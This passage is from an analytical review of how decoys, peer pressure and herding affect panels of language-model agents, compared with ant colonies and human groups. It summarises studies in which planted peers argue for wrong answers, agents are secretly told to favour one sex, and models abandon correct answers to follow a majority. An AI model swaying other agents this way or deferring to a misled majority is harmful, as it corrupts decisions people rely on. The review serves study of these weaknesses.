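dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j)

The first term subtracts agents in state k as they take part in encounters, and the second adds agents that end an encounter in state k. Agents in state i meet agents in state j at a rate proportional to xᵢxⱼ, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that the agent that was in state i ends up in state k. The shares stop changing when the two terms balance, which normally happens only when all agents use the same word.

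A word is stable if a group that has agreed on it tends to keep using it. For most word pairs, either only one word is stable, or both are but groups tend toward one of them because all the agents start with empty memories. When both are stable, a few lucky matches can lead a small group to settle on the other word. In a very large group, luck averages out and the group always settles on the same word, with some exceptions. For instance, large groups of Llama agents never agreed on "old" or "young", because neither word was firmly stable.

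The experiment measured preferences between words, not accuracy or context effects. It also rewarded agents for agreeing, whereas agents in a debate are normally asked for the best answer. The effect of group size remained when agents added short justifications for their choices, but Flint and colleagues say that reversals in that version need more testing.

They also do not show how a context-dependent change in individual agents would affect the group. Their results do suggest that testing models individually could miss such an effect. If a decoy changed how readily a model gave up a particular answer after a disagreement, but not its first answer, the model would show no context shift on its own, yet a group of such models could still choose differently because of the decoy.

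### Why agents give up their own answers

Agents in a debate gain no points by matching each other, but they often follow the majority anyway. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, had one agent read five peers' answers and reasons before making a final decision. They instructed some peers to argue for a particular wrong answer. Most models coped with one or two misleading peers, but their accuracy fell sharply with three. When all five were misleading, Gemma 3 12B was right less than 10% of the time.

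Following a majority is often sensible. When all five peers were honest, they generally left accuracy unchanged or improved it slightly. But an agent cannot tell a well-informed majority from one whose members are wrong for the same reason. A decoy could produce such a majority even if no peer is deceptive. Like a meta-judge, the deciding agent in this experiment read the peers' answers once and then decided. The resistance that Ma and colleagues found in meta-judges may therefore depend on having judges that make different mistakes.

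When models in the minority switch to the majority's choice, the winner of the vote does not change. If a decoy sways three models out of five, the target already wins three votes to two. If the other two models then switch, it wins five to zero, and the developer no longer sees the disagreement that might have prompted a closer look. Discussion can change the winner only if a minority persuades some of the majority.

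Apparent expertise can let a minority of agents mislead the one that decides. Ko and colleagues varied the model behind the misleading peers, and larger models usually misled the deciding agent more. The peers had no titles or credentials, so their influence must have come from what they wrote. In several tasks, Qwen2.5 14B misled Qwen agents more than GPT-4o did, which suggests that a familiar style of argument may also make peers more persuasive. If a decoy sways the strongest model on a panel, that model's arguments could spread the effect to models that had resisted.

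Longer arguments can also make a minority more persuasive. Ko and colleagues had a single misleading peer write anything from one sentence to three paragraphs. On questions about social stereotypes, the longest version lowered Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy by about 3 to 4 percentage points. The larger Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy fell by about 10 points on questions that supplied enough information to answer, but hardly at all on questions that did not.

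Qwen2.5 14B did worse on academic questions when three misleading peers stressed their credibility or presented formal logic than when they argued neutrally. Persuasive style had no such effect on the 7B model. Ko and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their results show how a wrong answer can spread, but not how often a change of context would cause one.

Agents can sway each other without any arguments. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had agents recommend songs from a list of 48 newly generated ones. Each agent chose four titles, read the lyrics and recommended as many of the four as it liked. In some groups, agents saw how many recommendations each song had already received. For each of 13 models, Hashemi and colleagues ran 16 such groups of 720 agents and compared them with 1,440 agents who saw no counts.

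This experiment did measure a context effect, because the songs were the same in every condition. Some of the effect may not be bias, since popularity can be a legitimate clue to quality. The counts significantly changed the distribution of recommendations for all 13 models. Half of the groups also saw the songs in order of popularity, which increased the change for 12 of the models. In those groups, for every model, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted a song's later popularity better than did its appeal to agents who saw no counts.

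Different songs became popular in different groups because of chance early on. Averaging the recommendations of several separate groups might therefore cancel part of the effect. Adding agents to one group would not reliably do so, because later recommendations did not consistently move back towards the songs that agents preferred when they saw no counts. More capable models were less affected, with a rank correlation of −0.85 between a model's score on a general capability index and the change in its recommendations when songs appeared in order of popularity.

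Biases can also build up when agents pass work along a chain. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, had agents predict which of 395 students would pass mathematics. One agent described patterns in the data, a second agent and a conventional statistical model each made a prediction, and a judge agent decided whenever the two predictions disagreed. Wu and colleagues then secretly instructed some agents to favour female students in borderline cases, and measured how much the gap between male and female students' predicted failure rates changed.

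With Gemini 3, the instruction moved the gap by 7.7 points when only the predicting agent had it, 10.3 when only the describing agent did, and 0.8 when only the judge did. When all three had it, the gap moved by 36.6 points, almost twice the sum. A likely reason is that biased predictions disagree with the statistical model more often, which gives a biased judge more cases to decide.

Wu and colleagues' figures do not support their claim that other models showed a similar pattern. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.6+, instructing both agents had a smaller effect than the sum of the effects of instructing each one separately. For GPT-5.4 the effect was larger than the sum, but the difference could be due to chance. Even with Gemini 3, in a simpler chain with no judge or statistical model, instructing both agents moved the gap by 49.7 points, while the separate effects added up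 to 70.4. The instruction also told the agents to be biased, so it was not irrelevant context.

### Hiding who gave which answer

Some of the pressure to conform comes from labels. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) studied groups of five copies of a model in which each copy saw one peer's answer. When the two answers differed, in most cases the model adopted its peer's answer more often than it repeated its own. On school mathematics problems, however, Mistral 7B tended to keep its own answer.

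Choi and colleagues separate a model's beliefs from the weight it gives to each source. Let a be its prior belief in its own answer and b its belief in the peer's, and let v and w be the weights it gives to hearing each of them. If these are the only two plausible answers, then

P(adopts the peer's answer) = (b + w)/(a + b + v + w)

If a is 3 and b is 1, the model's belief in its own answer is three times as strong as its belief in the peer's, which is a good reason to keep its own. With a weight of 1 on both sources, it adopts the peer's answer a third of the time. Raising only the peer's weight to 5 increases this to 60%, although the model's beliefs haven't changed.

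The remedy is to remove the labels that identify which answer is the model's own. With labels, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model taking MMLU, a test of general knowledge, adopted its peer's answer more often than it repeated its own, and the two rates differed by 0.608. Without labels, the difference was 0.024. This is good evidence that the labels caused most of the deference, but it does not show that the decisions improved, because a model that no longer favours its peer may still choose the wrong answer.

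Hiding identities also doesn't remove other influences, such as several anonymous answers agreeing or one answer having a longer argument. If a decoy has swayed both models in an exchange, they have no disagreement for anonymity to help resolve.

### Debate against plain voting

Wynn and colleagues compared majority votes before and after a debate. They formed ten groups of three from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, some with three copies of one model and others mixed. Each group answered 100 questions from each of three tests, and the researchers ran the experiment five times.

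| Test | Groups that did better after debate | Average change in accuracy | Range of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense (CommonSenseQA) | 0 of 10 | −3.4 points | −8.0 to −0.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 3 of 10 | −3.4 | −12.0 to +5.6 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 6 of 10 | +0.3 | −6.8 to +4.4 |

Most of the individual accuracy figures have standard errors of 1 to 4 points, so the smallest changes are weak evidence. The losses on common-sense questions are stronger evidence because they are consistent. Debate may do better in mathematics because models can check each other's working line by line, whereas common-sense questions give them less to check. Choices between beers or job applicants probably also give them less to check.

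The group with one copy of each model gained the most on general knowledge, where its accuracy rose from 57.8% to 63.4%, and it also improved in mathematics, from 86.8% to 90.2%. Three different models may often give three different answers, so a plain vote has no majority, but discussion can produce one. Even after debating, this group was less accurate on all three tests than GPT-4o mini working alone.

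Across all the groups, models changed from a right answer to a wrong one more often than the reverse. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when neither of the others agreed with it. Telling them they would earn a payoff only for correct answers did not significantly reduce changes from right to wrong. Earlier studies were more favourable. Wynn and colleagues cite 2023 work by Yilun Du and others in which debate among copies of a single model improved accuracy in arithmetic and other reasoning. The models Wynn and colleagues tested are small and now old, so stronger ones might resist bad arguments better.

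This experiment measured only accuracy, but a similar design would work for context effects. An experimenter would run each debate with and without a decoy, then calculate the context shift from the votes before the debate and again from the votes after it. The difference between the two shifts would be the effect of the debate.

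## Comparison with ant colonies and human groups

Ant colonies are the clearest case of a group that avoids a decoy effect its members show when alone. The evidence comes from *Temnothorax*, a genus of tiny ants whose colonies can each live inside a nutshell. When its nest is destroyed, a colony has to agree on a new one, and researchers can control which sites are available.

### Nest choices by colonies and single ants

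Edwards and Pratt (2009), in *Rationality in collective decision-making by ant colonies*, found that decoys had no detectable effect on how 26 ant colonies chose between two nests. Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes the design. Nest A had a dark interior, which suggests thick walls, but its large entrance was hard to defend. Nest B had a small entrance but a bright interior. The colonies split about evenly between them, so a decoy could have tipped the choice. Edwards and Pratt then added decoys, such as a nest like B with an even brighter interior, which should have made B more popular. Similar decoys do sway single honeybees and hummingbirds choosing between sources of nectar.

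If each colony chose once from each menu, the difference between two menus would have a standard error of up to about 14 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a shift of 9 points, the average among the students in 1982. The experiment also tested only colonies, so it didn't show that they do better than their members.

Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, gave isolated ants and intact colonies the same choice between two nests, a comparison that is missing for language models. The isolated ants switched their preference after visiting an unattractive decoy, while the colonies preferred the same nest with or without it. Sasaki and Pratt conclude that a group can suppress its members' systematic errors as well as their random ones.

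A worker ant rarely chooses a nest alone, and an isolated ant visits more sites than it would as part of a colony. The bias seen in isolated ants may therefore not arise inside the colony, in which case there would be no bias for the colony to cancel.

### How a colony compares nests

An ant colony's scouts search for nests separately. A scout that accepts a nest leads another ant to it, and the second ant inspects the nest and may recruit others. Scouts recruit more ants to better nests. Once enough ants have gathered at one site, they start carrying their nestmates there, which is much faster than leading them. The colony's choice depends on which site gains ants faster, and most scouts never need to visit both. A decoy nest can't change how a scout judges another nest if the scout has never been inside the decoy.

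Differences in decision time support this account. In *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018) timed isolated ants and colonies choosing between a nest with a small entrance, which these ants prefer, and one with a large entrance. Comparing nests directly should make a decision slower with two nests than with one. If support for each nest instead builds separately until one reaches a threshold, the decision should be faster with two. Isolated ants were slower with two nests, and colonies were faster. Neither model fitted perfectly, but the contrast suggests that isolated ants compare nests directly and colonies mostly don't.

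A simple race would also guarantee regularity. Let T_A, T_B and T_D be the times at which nests A, B and D would reach the threshold. B wins if its time is the shortest, so

P(B wins against A and D) = P(T_B < T_A and T_B < T_D) ≤ P(T_B < T_A) = P(B wins against A)

Adding D can take wins away from B but cannot give it new ones. This argument assumes that D's presence does not change the times for A and B. An ant that judges B more favourably after visiting D would violate this assumption.

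In *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options*, Robinson, Feinerman and Franks (2014) tested whether a colony needs any ants that have seen both nests to choose between two nests. They glued a radio tag to every worker in six colonies and fitted automatic doors to a good nest and a poor one. In one condition, an ant that had entered either nest could not enter the other until the colony had chosen. In the control condition, ants could enter both.

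| | Comparison blocked | Comparison allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Three colonies, nests far apart | all chose the good nest | all chose the good nest |
| Three colonies, nests close together | one chose the good nest, two split | all three split |
| Median time until carrying began | 38 minutes | 38 minutes |

Even when ants could enter both nests, only 13 of the 115 active scouts did. The results fit a rule in which each ant judges a nest against an internal standard, then either recruits nestmates to it or keeps searching.

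This is good evidence that colonies can choose well without individual comparisons, although six colonies are too few to rule out a small benefit from such comparisons. It is weaker evidence about decoys, because neither nest was a decoy. In a direct test, every scout would have to visit the decoy before the colony chose. If limited exposure protects colonies from the decoy effect, they should then start to show it.

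On an AI panel, by contrast, each model usually sees all the options, like the isolated ant. The panel can then only combine choices that the decoy has already affected.

### When recruitment creates a context effect

Recruitment is a form of positive feedback, because support for a nest attracts more support. Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011), in *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, argue that this can itself make a group's preferences depend on the menu, even if no member compares options. In their model, the commitment xᵢ to option i changes according to

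dxᵢ/dt = φFᵢ − νxᵢ

The first term is the inflow of supporters, where φ sets the overall strength of the feedback and Fᵢ depends on the option's quality and its current support relative to its rivals. The second term is the loss of supporters at a constant rate ν. In the main version, an option's attraction grows more than proportionally with its support, so a small lead can become a large one.

Adding options spreads the same inflow more thinly, which can stop any option from building a self-reinforcing lead. In one of the model's examples, 96% of the group commits to the better of two options. With a third option, only 36% commits to the best one and 32% to each of the others. The odds between the best option and a given rival fall from 24:1 to about 9:8, which is a large violation of menu independence.

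Stronger feedback would help the group choose among three options but can harm its choice between two, because an early lead for the worse option can become permanent when feedback is too strong. A group whose feedback suits four options may therefore choose less well between two. Adding inferior options could then raise the best option's chance of winning, which would violate regularity.

This context effect differs from the attraction effect because the options in the model have only an overall quality. An added option therefore cannot be worse than one rival on every attribute and better than another on some. The model explains why the number of options might matter, but not why a decoy would favour the option it resembles.

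Nicolis and colleagues use the strength of feedback to explain why ants and slime moulds behave differently. A slime mould, an amoeba-like organism that grows tubes towards food, changes its preferences between foods when more are on offer. Its feedback is strong because it builds tubes quickly and they stay in place. Ants lead each other to nests one at a time, which is weak feedback, and in the model weak feedback produces a single stable outcome. Weak feedback is therefore a second possible reason, alongside limited exposure, why the colonies resist decoys. The explanation is incomplete, however, because ants start carrying nestmates to a site once it has enough ants, and this is much stronger feedback, as Nicolis and colleagues acknowledge.

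Feedback can worsen decisions in ant colonies too. Sasaki, Granovskiy and Mann (2013), in *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, varied the difference in quality between two nests. Colonies chose the better nest more often than isolated ants when the difference was small, but isolated ants did better when it was large. In their model, both results come from positive feedback, which amplifies a small difference into a clear decision but can lock the colony into a poor early choice.

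Condorcet's theorem shows that independent majority voting would not produce that reversal. The colony can do worse because ants influence each other's decisions. AI agents that see each other's choices, like those recommending songs, face the same risk, but a panel that votes silently avoids it.

### Human groups

Human groups are a closer match for AI panels than ant colonies are, because people deciding together usually all see the same options. Kerr and colleagues reviewed studies that compared individuals with groups and found that neither was consistently more biased. Their theory explains how the studies could all be sound and still disagree.

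Part of the explanation is that "bias" covers opposite mistakes. One is using information that should not matter, such as a defendant's looks or a decoy in a choice between beers. Another is ignoring information that should matter, such as how common a disease is when judging whether a patient has it. If group discussion makes members respond more strongly to everything they are told, the group will be more biased than its members on the first kind of problem and less biased on the second.

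Whether groups seem less biased than individuals also depends on how bias is measured. Suppose a gamble and a certain payment are equally good, and people choose the gamble 75% of the time under one wording and 90% under another. By the earlier calculation for majority votes, groups of eleven would choose it about 97% and almost 100% of the time. The gap between wordings would shrink from 15 percentage points to about 3, but groups would favor the gamble more strongly than individuals under both wordings.

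| Measure of bias | Individuals | Groups of eleven |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two wordings | 15 points | 3 points |
| Distance from an even split, second wording | 40 points | 50 points |

Comparing the wordings suggests that groups reduce the bias, but comparing the second wording with an even split suggests that they increase it. For decoys, the difference between contexts is the right measure.

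Kerr and colleagues add that biasing information can change how a group reaches its decision, as well as what its members think. A decoy might do this by giving members an argument that is easy to agree on. The voting formulas would then be wrong even with accurate figures for every member, because they use a fixed decision rule.

Slaughter, Bagger and Li (2006) tested decoys on human groups in *Context effects on group-based employee selection decisions*. Individuals and groups chose among three job candidates, including a decoy who was worse than only one of the other two. The decoy effect appeared in both individual and group decisions, but only when the decision-makers knew they would have to justify how they had reached their decision.

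This is the closest human counterpart to a decoy test on an AI panel, and the groups still showed the effect. Having to justify a choice may contribute to it, because "she is better than this other candidate on every count" is an easy reason to give, and only the target's supporters can use it. If so, asking models to write reasons for a judge or for each other could strengthen a decoy effect.

Other experiments with people suggest that how a group decides and how hard the problem is both matter. Curşeu, Jansen and Chappin (2013), in *Decision Rules and Group Rationality*, had 617 students answer ten questions about framing, probability and uncertain odds, first alone and then in 176 small groups. Members of 91 groups discussed each question until they agreed, while members of the other 85 gave their views to a randomly chosen leader, who decided.

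Individuals scored 4.4 out of 10 on average, and groups scored 5.1. Some of this gain may come from seeing the questions a second time, but that would not explain why the groups that sought consensus improved more than those with a leader. On average, groups did not beat their best member. The score counted correct answers and did not measure context shifts.

The leader's role resembles a meta-judge's. However, Ma and colleagues found that debate among models harmed consistency more than a meta-judge did, so the students' results are not a reason to prefer debate.

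*Propagation of individual bias through group judgment* (2002) reports that majority rule combined people's information well on some probability problems but did not reduce individual bias on the hardest ones. Voting theory predicts this result if most people make the same mistake on hard problems.

### What a panel could borrow from ants

The most useful lesson from the ants is that a developer could control which options each model sees. But dividing the options among models is not enough if the rule for combining their answers lets the decoy influence the choice again.

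Suppose 30 models each compare two of three beers, A, B and D, where D is a decoy for B. Ten models compare each pair. The ten that compare A and B split evenly. All ten that compare B and D choose B, but only seven of the ten that compare A and D choose A, because D is better than A in one respect.

| Pair shown | Votes for A | Votes for B | Votes for D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5 | 5 | – |
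| B and D | – | 10 | 0 |
| A and D | 7 | – | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 15 | 3 |

B wins, although no model saw the full menu and the direct comparison between A and B was a tie. B has the higher vote total because it beats D more reliably than A does, much as it would in a Borda count. The developer could avoid this by letting only the ten direct votes decide between A and B, but that would ignore the other 20 models on that question.

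Ants avoid the problem in another way, by judging each nest against a standard that doesn't depend on the other nests. *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality* (Yamamoto and Hasegawa, 2017) shows how a group can find the best option even if its members can answer only yes or no. Suppose ten models have different minimum standards, from 1 to 10, and each votes for every beer that meets its standard. A beer worth 7 gets seven votes, one worth 6 gets six, and a decoy worth 4 gets four. Removing the decoy doesn't change the other totals. If all ten models had a minimum standard of 5, the first two beers would tie with ten votes each. Yamamoto and Hasegawa found such variation among workers of the ant *Myrmica kotokui*, whose colonies preferred the better of two options.

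Differences between models could therefore help for a reason mostly unrelated to cancelling errors. The models would still need reasonably stable standards, and scoring options separately can reduce accuracy, as it did for Jev.

A developer may be able to get this protection from a single model by asking about each option in a new conversation, so that the model judges each one without seeing the others. An isolated ant can't judge nests this way because it seems to remember the ones it has visited, including the decoy.

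Panels of AI models resemble ant colonies less in other ways. Scouts gather evidence by visiting nests, whereas models on a panel usually read the same descriptions, so an error in one description can mislead all of them. Curşeu and colleagues also point out that natural selection acts on the choices of whole colonies, and that animal groups get prompt, clear feedback on choices that affect their survival. Developers mostly train models to answer well individually, so there is less reason to expect the models' interactions to correct their biases.

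Separating the options also protects only against biases that come from seeing them together. A "best seller" label can still sway a model that sees only that product, and a slanted question can sway every model that reads it.
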